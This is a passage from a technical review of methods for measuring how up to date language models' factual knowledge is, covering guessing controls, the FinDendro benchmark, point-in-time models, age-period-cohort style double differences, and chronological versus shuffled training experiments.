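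One answer may also be correct most of the time. For example, a monthly question might ask whether a central bank raised, lowered or kept its interest rate. A model that always answers "unchanged" scores 92% in a year with one change and 42% in a year with seven. If the second year is more recent, the model will seem to know only about half as much about it as about the first.

Weak wrong options have a similar effect. A model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest will score 47.5%. If each question for 2025 includes two wrong options that the model can easily rule out, it will score 65% for that year, and the curve of scores by year will rise even though the model still knows only 30% of the answers.

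Researchers can remove some guessable questions by hand, as Pęzik's team did with news events. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had two people remove predictable events from a list covering 2007 to 2022. The researchers also asked for the exact date of each event, which is hard to guess.

### FinDendro

In October 2026, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* introduced FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026. Analysts often test a forecasting method on past data, but the test is misleading if the model already knows the outcomes. To measure that knowledge, FinDendro's developers had to separate it from successful guessing.

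| Type of fact | Facts | Used in the knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly economic figures, such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price | 1,353 | 715 |
| Month-end share prices of 50 large companies | 540 | 292 |
| Whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised, lowered or kept its target interest rate that month | 333 | 333 |

Each numerical question has four options, spaced roughly one typical monthly change apart. For consumer price inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the correct answer is 3.0%. Across the questions, the correct value is equally likely to be the lowest, second-lowest, second-highest or highest option, so always choosing a middle value does no better than random guessing. The answer key uses figures as first published, so later revisions do not make the correct answer ambiguous.

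The close spacing makes the wrong options plausible, but a model could still answer some questions correctly by repeating the previous month's value. If inflation had been 3.0% in May as well, a model that remembered May's figure would get June right without knowing June's figure. This works whenever the monthly change is less than half the gap between options, as it was for 47% of the numerical facts. The developers left those facts out of the knowledge score and kept the other 1,007.

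"Unchanged" is the right answer to the interest rate questions in 78% of months. The developers therefore used balanced accuracy. They calculated the share of correct answers separately for months with a rise, a cut and no change, and averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" gets 0%, 0% and 100%, for a balanced accuracy of one third.

With both controls, the score expected from chance is

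(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

Even with these controls, a model may beat chance by following trends. If mortgage rates have risen for five months, a higher figure is a sensible guess for the sixth. The developers acknowledge that they removed only the simplest strategy of this kind. On the numerical facts that remain, a model that always picks the option nearest last month's value scores zero, because that option is always wrong. Balanced accuracy also helps little over short periods, because six months of rate decisions may all have the same outcome.

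#### What the models knew and claimed to know

A second version of each question lists every option twice, once with a claim to know the value and once as a guess. The developers set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. They take the model's knowledge to end in the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Knowledge ends | Reported cutoff |
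|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | Third quarter of 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | Third quarter of 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | First quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | Second quarter of 2021 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but labelled only 38% of the facts as known. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the labels cover all 2,226 facts and the accuracy covers only 1,340. But GPT-5 was also right about 61% of the facts it labelled as unknown. That figure was 75% for the period up to its boundary and 33% afterwards. For example, it correctly chose $55.51 as Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but labelled the answer a guess. A researcher who counted such answers as guesses would greatly overestimate how easy the questions are to guess.

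Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had the opposite problem. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts but answered only 36–37% correctly.

#### How far monthly figures represent other facts

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on FinDendro fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but it did well on Pęzik and colleagues' questions about news up to February 2023. The FinDendro boundary therefore seems to mark the end of the model's recall of exact figures, not of its knowledge in general.

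Monthly figures are unusual facts because a new one replaces each of them after a few weeks, and neighbouring values are often nearly the same. A coach's name may appear in reports for years. Crane and colleagues found that models recalled some recent statistics precisely and did worse further back in time, whereas on KairosQA models usually do worse on recent years. Accuracy plotted by year could therefore rise for economic figures and fall for coaches, even for the same model.

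Results also differ within FinDendro, where GPT-4o was right about only 33% of share prices, well below its overall score. The boundaries are imprecise too, because from 2021 onwards two quarters contain about 58 scored facts, giving each point on the curve a margin of error of around 13 percentage points.

FinDendro's controls are easier to apply to other question sets than its dates are. For example, a researcher with a set of questions about coaches could remove every question whose answer was also valid a year earlier. This would exclude the 2025 question about the Charlotte Hornets, because Charles Lee was already their coach at the end of 2024.

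### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that a model can pass only by guessing, because it cannot have learned the answers. Its score estimates g. The simplest version uses questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends.

Pęzik and colleagues did this with a Polish-developed version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, the model received full marks for 7.9% of its answers and half marks for 10.7%. They attribute the full marks to lucky guesses and grading errors. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got all 15 wrong. The result of a control therefore depends on how often the model guesses as well as how easy the questions are to guess, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

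The control also fails if the model was trained on some of the answers, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) suggests the model's release date as a safer limit than its reported cutoff.

Jia shows how much the choice of start date can affect an estimate of guessing. He gave models a month's economic data with the date removed and asked them to identify the month. One model correctly dated 11 of the 16 months after January 2025 (69%), but its measured knowledge extended well into that period, so it may have recalled some of those dates rather than inferred them. Of the eight months beyond its measured knowledge, it dated three correctly (38%). This is a cleaner estimate of guessing, though eight answers are very few.

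Even if the cutoff date is correct, questions from after it may differ from earlier ones in difficulty and in how easily their answers can be guessed. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes 254 puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards, after the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models tested. A lower score on these puzzles could mean that the models had seen some of the older ones in training, or that the newer ones are harder. Answers may also become harder to guess if, for example, a central bank that seldom changed its rate before the cutoff changes it often afterwards. FinCutBench's developers avoided comparing different sets of questions by giving the same ones to models too old to know the answers, but older models may also be worse at guessing.

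### Point-in-time models

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a fixed date. Such a point-in-time model cannot have seen the answer to any later question, if its training text is dated correctly.

*Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced TiMaGPT, a series with one model for each year from 2011 to 2022. Its developers rebuilt Wikipedia as it stood on 31 December of each year and combined it with news articles. They kept the ratio of news to Wikipedia at 60 to 40 so that changes in the mix would not affect comparisons between years. Each model has about 117 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

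They also tried training the 2022 model further on older text, which takes less compute than training a new model. They measured perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020, in the years around each inauguration. The retrained models had far lower perplexity on the names than the true point-in-time models did, even two years before the leaders took office. Further training on old text had not removed the 2022 model's later information, so a reliable control has to be trained from scratch.

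Other series are larger. ChronoGPT-Instruct, from *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), includes versions whose training data and instruction examples both end in a given year, the earliest being 1999. The models in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion weights. To keep later knowledge out of the instruction examples, its developers built them from the words in each year's documents, adding only simple connecting words.

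FinDendro's developers tested eleven models from these three series. Many models simply chose the first option, so the developers ranked the answers by probability instead. Accuracy was between 27% and 29% up to the training cutoffs and between 25% and 28% after them. None of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

These models are poor controls because they knew almost none of the answers from before their cutoffs either. Their scores suggest that the answer options are little help to a model that is guessing blindly, but they are weak evidence about a larger model, which might follow a trend or rule out an implausible price. Their poor recall is unsurprising given Smith and colleagues' finding that small models asked about less common topics make up formulaic answers.

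Larger historical models give better evidence of whether questions can be guessed. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on explaining 1,744 historical events and giving the year of each. The instruction-tuned version of Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights and a 1930 cutoff, was fully correct on 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of later ones. When the year did not have to be right, the scores were 53.3% and 0.9%. This is good evidence that the questions are almost impossible to guess, since the model could answer questions of the same form about earlier events. However, a model trained on text up to 1930 may seldom name a year like 1985, which would keep its score on later events near zero when the year is required.

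It is also hard to keep newer text out of these models' training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of their 1913 model's correct answers about later events, including one about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to journals that the library had dated by the year each series began.

For questions about recent years, the most promising candidates are the models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). They have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens. Their general language ability approaches that of Gemma 3 4B. FinDendro's developers did not test them.

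Perplexity is a more sensitive test for small models, but it can mislead. The 2020 DatedGPT model's perplexity rose steadily on company news headlines from after 2020. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) looked for a similar rise in a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, using histories that describe events year by year. Four general-purpose models without that cutoff showed no rise, but several models of older Chinese text did, whether or not their training text stopped in 1840. A comparison model therefore needs to resemble the tested model in everything except its cutoff.

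### Correcting a score for chance

Once a researcher has an estimate of g, rearranging the earlier formula gives the share of answers the model knew:

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

GPT-5 scored 0.76 on FinDendro, where chance is 0.27. Corrected for guessing, its score is (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.67. But GPT-5 was right 33% of the time on questions from after its boundary. If that is its true success rate when guessing, the corrected score is 0.64.

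The correction needs a separate value of g for each year, because subtracting the same amount from every year's score would leave any slope caused by guessing. It also assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options, which a stale model does not do. For example, a model that picks Steve Clifford for every question about the Hornets' coach in 2025 scores zero, which the formula corrects to −0.33 when there are four options. A score below chance is a sign that the model tends to pick a particular wrong answer, which may well be an old one.

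### Estimating difficulty from people and from other models

Correcting for chance does not make hard questions comparable with easy ones, so a researcher also needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model being tested. One option is to ask people how obscure each subject is and how many answers seem plausible, then compare years using questions with similar ratings.

People can also rate guessability, but they tend to find an event more predictable once they know how it turned out. Liu and colleagues cite this hindsight bias as a parallel to the problem they study in models. It is better to show raters the question and its options without the answer, and to choose raters who do not follow the subject. Even then, a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, such as one about an exchange rate from 2006, which few people remember.

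Another option is to estimate difficulty from many models' answers. In a common statistical approach, each model has an ability a and each question a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(b − a))

A program then finds the values of a and b that best fit the table of right and wrong answers. If both strong and weak models miss a question about 2018, the program gives it a high b. On Pęzik's news test, most models' scores dip for August 2021. This method can detect that kind of difficulty, because most of those models have training data from well after that month.

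Estimating question difficulty from models' scores works badly if the models share a cutoff. Suppose ten models have training data ending in December 2023 and all score near chance on questions about late 2024. The program that estimates difficulty has no information about cutoffs, so it will rate those questions as extremely hard. Adjusting the curve of accuracy by year for difficulty would then remove the decline, even though the models failed only because the events happened after their training data ended.

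To avoid this, a researcher can estimate each question's difficulty using only models whose training data extend well past the date the question asks about. For questions about 2024, those models will mostly be newer and more capable, which could make the questions look too easy. Including older questions that every model could have learned helps, because the program can use them to put older and newer models on the same scale of ability.

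## Separating freshness from frequency and difficulty

Even with well-matched questions and a correction for guessing, a falling year curve is hard to interpret. The newest questions are always closest to the end of the model's training data. With only one model, a researcher therefore cannot tell whether it does badly on questions about 2022 because of the year itself or because its training data ends then.

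### One curve, two explanations

If an answer became true in the year a question names, the question's lag is the cutoff year minus the question year. For a model whose training data end in December 2022, questions about 2022 have a lag of 0 and questions about 2019 have a lag of 3. Each later question year shortens the lag by one year. Suppose scores fall by five points with each later question year. The model may lose five points for each year the lag shortens, or each year's questions may be five points harder than the last. Both explanations predict the same curve, so adding more questions for each year would not distinguish them.

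Testing models with other cutoffs helps, because they face the 2019 questions at a different lag. But those models may also differ in general ability. The eight yearly checkpoints that Fabre and colleagues saved, for example, had very different amounts of training behind them. A simple additive model of the scores therefore has three terms besides the average μ:

S(c, y) = μ + a(c) + b(y) + g(c − y) + error

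Here S(c, y) is the score of a model with cutoff year c on questions about year y. The checkpoint term a(c) covers general ability, and b(y) covers how easy that year's questions are, including how easy they are to guess. The lag term g(c − y) shows how a model's recall of a fact changes with the time between the fact and the cutoff.

Because lag is c − y, these terms can trade places. For any number v, a researcher can add v points per year to the slope of g, subtract v from the slope of a and add v to the slope of b. The changes cancel out:

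v(c − y) − vc + vy = 0

Every predicted score stays the same, so no amount of data can determine v.

Sociologists and epidemiologists have long had the same problem separating the effects of age, period and cohort (generation), because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews the many attempts to solve it. For language models, lag corresponds to age, the cutoff to the survey year, and the question year to the birth year. The algebra is identical, but Fosse and Winship wrote only about people, so applying their results to question sets extends their work.

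They point out that a survey taken in a single year measures the slope for age minus the slope for cohort. Following one generation over time measures age plus period. The corresponding comparisons for language models are:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | Slope it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model, several question years | Checkpoint | Lag minus question year |
| Several cutoffs, one question year | Question year | Lag plus checkpoint |
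| Cutoff and question year move together | Lag | Checkpoint plus question year |

The problem affects only straight-line trends. According to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), statisticians have known since at least 1983 that they can estimate departures from a straight line without extra assumptions. If recall of a fact improves quickly for two years and then levels off, a researcher with enough cutoffs can detect the levelling off but not the curve's overall slope.

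Adding the terms together is also an assumption. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that this assumption is a more basic flaw in the classical model than the identification problem, because age, period and cohort may not have separate effects that add up. For language models, the additive form implies that two more years of lag help equally with facts from 2015 and facts from 2020, which is doubtful if the 2020 facts concern a pandemic that was widely covered on the web within weeks.

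### The double difference

Comparing two models on two question years removes part of the ambiguity. In this invented example, both models answer the same questions:

| | 2019 questions | 2022 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 cutoff | 44% (lag 3) | 30% (lag 0) |
| 2024 cutoff | 46% (lag 5) | 41% (lag 2) |
| Gain for the newer model | 2 points | 11 points |

The double difference is 11 − 2 = 9 points. Comparing the models on the same questions removes b(y), the difficulty of each year. Subtracting one gain from the other removes any general advantage that the newer model has in both years. Only lag terms remain:

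[g(2) − g(0)] − [g(5) − g(3)] = 9

In words, the gain from lag 0 to lag 2 is nine points larger than the gain from lag 3 to lag 5.

The double difference cancels out a linear lag effect. If each year of lag added four points, both gains would be eight points and the double difference would be zero, just as it would be if lag had no effect. The nine points therefore measure how much smaller the later gain is than the early one. They are close to the early gain itself only if the later gain is near zero.

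That assumption is plausible if most writing about an event appears soon afterwards, but people may keep mentioning a coach for as long as he has the job. Kandpal and colleagues found a gain of ten points for each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, going from three years of steady coverage to five would add about two points. The later gain could also be negative if newer models have partly forgotten older facts.

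Each assumption about the later gain leads to a different early gain and a different estimate of the newer model's general advantage:

| Assumed gain from lag 3 to 5 | Gain from lag 0 to 2 | General advantage of the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| 0 points | 9 points | 2 points |
| 2 points | 11 points | 0 points |
| 4 points | 13 points | −2 points |

All four rows fit the scores perfectly. Fosse and Winship recommend reporting a range in such cases, based on assumptions that are easier to defend than a single value. We can rule out the last row if we assume that the newer model is at least as capable in general as the older one, and the first if we assume that facts don't become harder to recall between lag 3 and lag 5. The early gain is then between 9 and 11 points.

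The example also suggests that, if the lag effect is complete by lag 2, lag accounts for nine points of the older model's 14-point decline and harder questions about 2022 account for the other five. If recall continues to improve after lag 2, lag accounts for more than nine points.

### When to adjust for frequency

Knowledge becomes stale partly because newer facts appear less often in the training text. A new coach's name is rare there because he is new, so the model gives his predecessor's name. Old copies of Wikipedia articles had a similar effect in the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Adjusting for frequency therefore removes much of the staleness from the result, although users would still get outdated answers.

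Difficulty differs from frequency in that a researcher should always try to remove its effect. If questions about 2022 happen to have more plausible wrong answers, that has no bearing on how up to date the model is.

Whether to adjust for frequency depends on the purpose of the test. To find out how current a model's answers are in use, a researcher should not adjust for it, because an outdated answer affects users whatever its cause. To find out whether training favours older text when exposure is equal, the researcher should compare old and new facts that appear equally often.

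Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about 2019 and 40% of questions about 2022. Among facts with 500 to 1,000 relevant pages, it correctly answers 52% for 2019 and 49% for 2022. The model is 20 points worse on the newer facts in use, but only three points worse at equal exposure. Its developer would probably gain more from collecting more text about 2022 than from changing how the model learns.

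Matching facts on page counts can introduce a new bias. A fact from 2022 that reached 600 pages by the end of that year probably concerns a famous subject, while a fact from 2019 may have needed four years to reach that count. Matching on a popularity proxy as well, such as page views, would reduce this bias. The researcher should also match on the number of pages that support the previous answer.

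Counts might also help with the identification problem. Fosse and Winship describe studies that replace one of the three time variables with a measured cause. One study of women's employment used the unemployment rate in place of the calendar year. A researcher testing language models could similarly replace lag with the number of pages that state the fact. This works only if lag affects the score entirely through that number. To check this, the researcher can add the curved part of the lag effect back into the statistical model. If it still predicts scores, lag also affects them through something else, such as the order of training.

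If the measured cause rises linearly with the variable it replaces, the original problem returns. This would happen if coverage added exactly 100 pages every month. In practice, the problem should be avoidable because some subjects get far more coverage than others, and recall seems to follow the logarithm of the page count more closely than the count itself.

### Varying the training period and the test period

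Researchers compared models from different periods before question sets such as KairosQA existed. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) kept each test set fixed and varied the date of the training examples, because test sets from different periods may differ in difficulty. They also kept the amount of training data roughly constant, so the models should have differed little in general ability.

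Fine-tuning on examples from the wrong period lowered scores much more on some tasks than on others. Scores fell by 7.7 points for each year between the training and test data when the task was identifying an American politician's party from a tweet, but by about 0.3 when it was predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. All the models started from the same version of GPT-2, so only the fine-tuning examples changed.

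#### News articles and government officials

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two 287-million-parameter models on the same amount of text. The first model's text ended in September 2017, while the control model's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They tested both models on 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019, none of which were in the control model's training data.

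The researchers noted that perplexity varies from month to month for reasons unrelated to staleness, such as the length of the documents. They therefore compared the two models' perplexity on the same month:

| Test documents | Control's training text from 2018–2019 | Extra perplexity of the older model |
|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews) | 34.8% | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 7.9% |

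The older model's disadvantage was largest where the control's training data had the most text from the test period. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth in new documents in two of the collections. One would also expect this if the amount of recent text matters as well as its presence.

The older model's disadvantage grew as the test months moved further from its training data. This growth is a double difference over time, so a linear lag effect would again cancel, because both models' lags shrink by a month with each new test month. The growing gap means each extra month hurts performance more beyond the end of the training data than within it. The gap was widest for proper nouns and numbers, and it grew faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. A model with 448 million parameters performed better overall, but its disadvantage grew at much the same rate.

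Lazaridou and colleagues also trained models on news ending in each year from 2012 to 2019 and asked each model the same 438 questions about who held government posts in 2019. Models whose training ended earlier were much less accurate. Question difficulty cannot explain the difference, because the questions were the same for every model. But the later models also had more years of news to learn from, so the comparison does not separate the effect of lag from that of general ability.

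In a separate test, the researchers gave two models, one trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009, questions about 2009 news together with the articles containing the answers. Both had an F1 score of 0.47. This is some evidence that the models had similar general ability and differed mainly in what they had learned about 2009.

#### Losses in both directions

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested whether newer text also makes a model worse at older tasks. They trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models, one each on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on dated examples of five tasks, including summarising news and identifying a news article's publisher, and tested it on examples from several periods.

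Performance fell when the pre-training text was older or newer than the test, and it fell more when the text was older. A one-year mismatch in pre-training lowered performance by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.84 points for a one-year mismatch in the task examples. Further training on examples from the test's period did not remove the loss from mismatched pre-training. The effect of pre-training date was much weaker and less consistent in models with 20 million parameters.

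Given these losses on older tests, the later gain in a double difference may not be close to zero. A model trained on newer text may get worse at older material, as in the −3 row of the invented example. Ngo and colleagues found the same pattern in the small models they tested on old news. Neither study tested factual recall directly, so any loss on a set like KairosQA could be much larger or smaller.

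#### TiC-LM

*TiC-LM* has 114 monthly slices, far more periods than the earlier studies. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on up to 440 billion tokens. They took the first 110 billion from May 2013 and divided the rest equally among the following months. They could then compare checkpoints from different months on text from all the other months.

Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the result of a reference model trained on all the months together:

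R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

Here E(i, j) is the log perplexity of the checkpoint from month i on text from month j, E*(j) is the reference model's log perplexity on the same text, and R is the regret. A regret of 0.145 means the checkpoint's perplexity is about 16% higher than the reference model's.

| Text used to update the model | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New month only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
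| Half new, half older text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |

A model updated only with new text did slightly better than the reference on the current month but lost much of its performance on older text. Using text from older months for half of each update, a practice called replay, removed most of that loss but made the model slightly worse on the current month. On most measures of general web text, replay combined with gradually smaller updates nearly matched or beat a series of seven models retrained from scratch, and it needed 62% less computation.

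Subtracting the reference model's result makes the months easier to compare, but it doesn't fully isolate freshness. The reference model has its own lag, which is 11 years for text from 2013 and zero for text from the final month, July 2024. If it also predicts text from the latest months badly, subtracting its result hides a weakness that both models share. A double difference avoids this problem because comparing two checkpoints on the same month cancels E*(j).

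On Li and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the model often performed best on a given month's version years after it had trained on that month's crawl, even without replay. They suggest that Common Crawl may collect Wikipedia's changes late. The late peak could also reflect a general improvement in the model at that point in training. A collection lag should make the peak come later for later versions of Wikipedia, whereas general improvement should put it at about the same checkpoint for all versions.

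Replay improved results for the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which was released in 2016. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. A single lag curve for all subjects would hide this difference.

The main limitation of *TiC-LM* is that its time-based tests measure perplexity. Li and colleagues tried accuracy-based versions, but random variation obscured the results. The study is therefore better evidence of how well models predict text from different periods than of how often they give up-to-date answers.

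### Measuring difficulty and exposure together

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, measured both the difficulty of individual programming and mathematics problems and how often each one appeared online, which none of the studies above did. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved older problems because those problems were in their training data.

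Most of their problems came from Codeforces, which has held programming contests since 2010. For each problem, they recorded the site's difficulty rating and counted mentions of its name or number on GitHub. They then fitted a regression to predict the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program passed, letting the effects of difficulty and GitHub mentions differ before and after the models' September 2021 cutoff.

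The results for GPT-4 on Codeforces are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

| | Before the cutoff (6,738 problems) | After the cutoff (1,378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more difficult | 0.084 | 0.204 |
| One unit more GitHub presence (log scale) | 1.045 | 1.000 |

Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more GitHub mentions, at a given difficulty. Among later problems, there was no such relationship (95% confidence interval 0.986 to 1.014). This is good evidence that exposure during training helped, because the advantage would probably have continued if widely shared problems were easier in some way that the ratings missed.

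The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimates before and after the cutoff (1.025 and 1.014) have overlapping confidence intervals. The models were also no better at recalling the titles of problems with more GitHub mentions, which is surprising if they had memorised those problems. Newer problems had been online for less than two years when the researchers counted mentions, so the counts may be a poorer measure of their popularity. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could affect both exposure and performance.

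Difficulty had a weaker effect after the cutoff, so a single difficulty correction for all years would have been wrong for these problems. A researcher studying changing facts should check whether the effect of difficulty also changes after the cutoff.

With only one cutoff, newer problems and unseen problems are the same set. A second model with a 2023 cutoff would strengthen the test. If exposure is responsible, GitHub mentions should predict that model's success on 2022 problems, but not GPT-4's.

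### A protocol for measuring freshness

These designs can be combined into a procedure for questions about changing facts:

1. **Fix the questions.** Give every model the same subjects, wording and answer options, and use the same subjects in every question year where possible. Record when each answer became true. James Borrego had coached the Charlotte Hornets since 2018, so for a model with a 2022 cutoff, a question about 2021 concerns a four-year-old fact. Annual prizes avoid this problem because each answer begins in the year the question names.

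2. **Test several cutoffs.** Use at least three models with the same design and, ideally, the same amount of training. Space the cutoffs as far apart as the question years. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) shows that unequal intervals make even the curved effects hard to identify. For example, if all the cutoffs are in even years, every question about an odd year has an odd lag, so a zigzag in the scores could come from either.

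3. **Add facts that never change.** The newer model's gain on these facts is an estimate of its general advantage. If it gains two points on them in the invented example, the later gain is zero and the early gain is nine points. This assumes that a more capable model improves equally on stable and changing facts.

4. **Count the evidence in the corpus.** For each cutoff, count the documents that support each answer, old and new. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) offers a useful distinction. It treats a fact as updated only if both the old and new training text contain it with different details, and as new only if the old text lacks it. A model has to overcome an earlier answer only in the case of an updated fact.

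5. **Correct each year for chance.** Do this before calculating the double difference. With four equally likely options in both years, the nine points in the example become 9 / 0.75 = 12 points of estimated knowledge.

6. **Report the double difference with its assumptions.** Give the early gain for a range of plausible later gains. Report the result without a frequency adjustment as a measure of how current the answers are, and the result at equal exposure as a measure of what training favours.

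7. **Calculate uncertainty by subject.** Answers about the same team or prize are related, so treating them as independent can make the margin of error too small or too large. Draw subjects at random with replacement, keep all of each subject's years and models together, and recalculate the double difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the range.

The margin of error can be large because a double difference combines the errors of four scores. With 500 independent questions behind each score in the example, it would be about 8.5 points either way, almost as large as the nine-point effect; with 2,000, it would be about 4.3. Resampling subjects also leaves out chance differences between training runs. Li and colleagues estimated those by repeating one of their runs three times, which is practical for small models but rarely for large ones.

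## Chronological and shuffled training compared

Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA for an experiment at Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, that tested whether a model learns recent facts better from web text in date order than from shuffled text. The experiment follows much of the protocol above. Its models share a design, have different cutoffs and answer the same dated questions.

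### How Kyutai trained the models

The chronological model has six billion parameters and trained on Common Crawl snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in order. Each year accounted for about 315 billion tokens and 75,000 of the 600,000 training steps. The shuffled model has the same design but trained on snapshots from 2020 to 2024 in random order. The researchers compared the two models after they had trained on the same number of tokens.

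The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, stayed at its maximum for most of the run. To produce each yearly checkpoint, the researchers lowered it to a tenth of the maximum over 30,000 steps. This cooldown lets the weights settle and usually improves a model's scores. The main run then continued from a copy of the weights saved before the cooldown.

Each cooldown used about 126 billion tokens, or 40% of a year's text. Each chronological checkpoint therefore finished training on text from its own final year, while the shuffled model finished on a mixture of text from five years.

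Both finished models score 77.0 on OLMES, a collection of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, according to *Sequential Helium 6B*, Kyutai's documentation page for the released models. The chronological model scored higher on MMLU's exam questions (59.2 against 56.9) but lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text (78.9 against 81.2). The 77.0 average evidently excludes MMLU, since a plain average of all ten listed tests gives 75.2 for the chronological model and 74.9 for the shuffled one.

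The chronological model lagged for much of its training and caught up late. The researchers suspected that the older snapshots contained poorer text, so they repeated the 2021 checkpoint's cooldown with text from 2024. Its OLMES score rose from 71.7 to 73.2. This is reasonable evidence that newer snapshots are better training material, but it also makes the tie at 77.0 less informative, because the chronological model finished on 2025 text that the shuffled model never saw. Better text may have offset some harm from training in date order.

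### The year curves

In cloze scoring on KairosQA, the shuffled model's curve peaks at 2015 and 2020, then drops steeply and approaches chance for 2024. Copies saved at different points in training have almost the same curve, so more training on the same mixture did not make the model more up to date. Although its training text runs to 2024, the shuffled model performs much like the chronological checkpoints for 2020 and 2021.

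The Kyutai team's explanation, repetition across crawls, is plausible. A fact from 2020 can appear in all five years of crawls, while a fact from late 2024 can appear only in the last few snapshots. KairosQA's filter may also contribute to the 2015 peak, because it probably makes questions about the years before 2018 easier.

Each chronological checkpoint does best on questions about the year just before its cutoff. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, so an unusually easy year cannot explain a peak that moves with the cutoff. A double difference can also detect this kind of peak.

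The final checkpoint, trained to 2025, has these cloze scores:

| Question year | Score | Share of answers known, if the rest are random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% | 12% |
| 2019 | 33.2% | 11% |
| 2020 | 32.4% | 10% |
| 2021 | 33.8% | 12% |
| 2022 | 35.2% | 14% |
| 2023 | 38.2% | 18% |
| 2024 | 38.6% | 18% |
| 2025 | 38.3% | 18% |

The margin of error is about 1.2 points, so scores for the last three years are level, but the rise from 2020 to 2024 is clear. The final model scores lowest on 2020, which is one of the shuffled model's two peaks. Even for its best year, the final model seems to have learned fewer than one in five of the answers.

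Later chronological checkpoints lost some older knowledge as they gained newer knowledge, as the Kyutai team acknowledges in its plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The loss is smaller when the models write their own answers, partly because later checkpoints have trained on more text and are better at producing answers for any year. Even then, performance peaks for years near the end date of a checkpoint's training data.

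### The extra year of text

The final chronological model trained on crawls from 2025, while the shuffled model's text stopped in 2024. The 2025 crawls cover Charles Lee's first full calendar year as head coach of the Charlotte Hornets and contain many pages looking back on 2024. The gap between the two models on questions about 2024 therefore combines the effect of training order with the benefit of an extra year of text.

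The chronological checkpoint for 2024 avoids this problem. Kyutai has released it along with a shuffled copy that trained on the same number of tokens:

| | Chronological, 2024 checkpoint | Shuffled, same token count |
|---|---|---|
| Total training text | 2.2 trillion tokens | 2.2 trillion tokens |
| Crawl years | 2018–2024 | 2020–2024 |
| Text from 2024 crawls | About 315 billion tokens | About 440 billion tokens, if each year contributed equally |

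The two still start in different years, but this difference should help the shuffled model with recent questions because, under the assumption in the table, it trained on about 40% more text from 2024.

In the published results, the chronological checkpoint nevertheless peaks at 2023, while the shuffled copy drops toward chance for 2024. This is good evidence that order affects freshness even without the extra year. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers plot these two curves but report exact yearly scores only for the final model and its averaged versions. They also trained only one model in each order. Other researchers could measure the gap without training a model, since both checkpoints and the questions are public.

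A shuffled model with a cooldown on 2024 text would be a useful third model to compare. If it matched the chronological checkpoint on recent questions, most of the benefit of chronological training would come from the last 126 billion tokens, and developers could keep shuffling the rest.

### Released models

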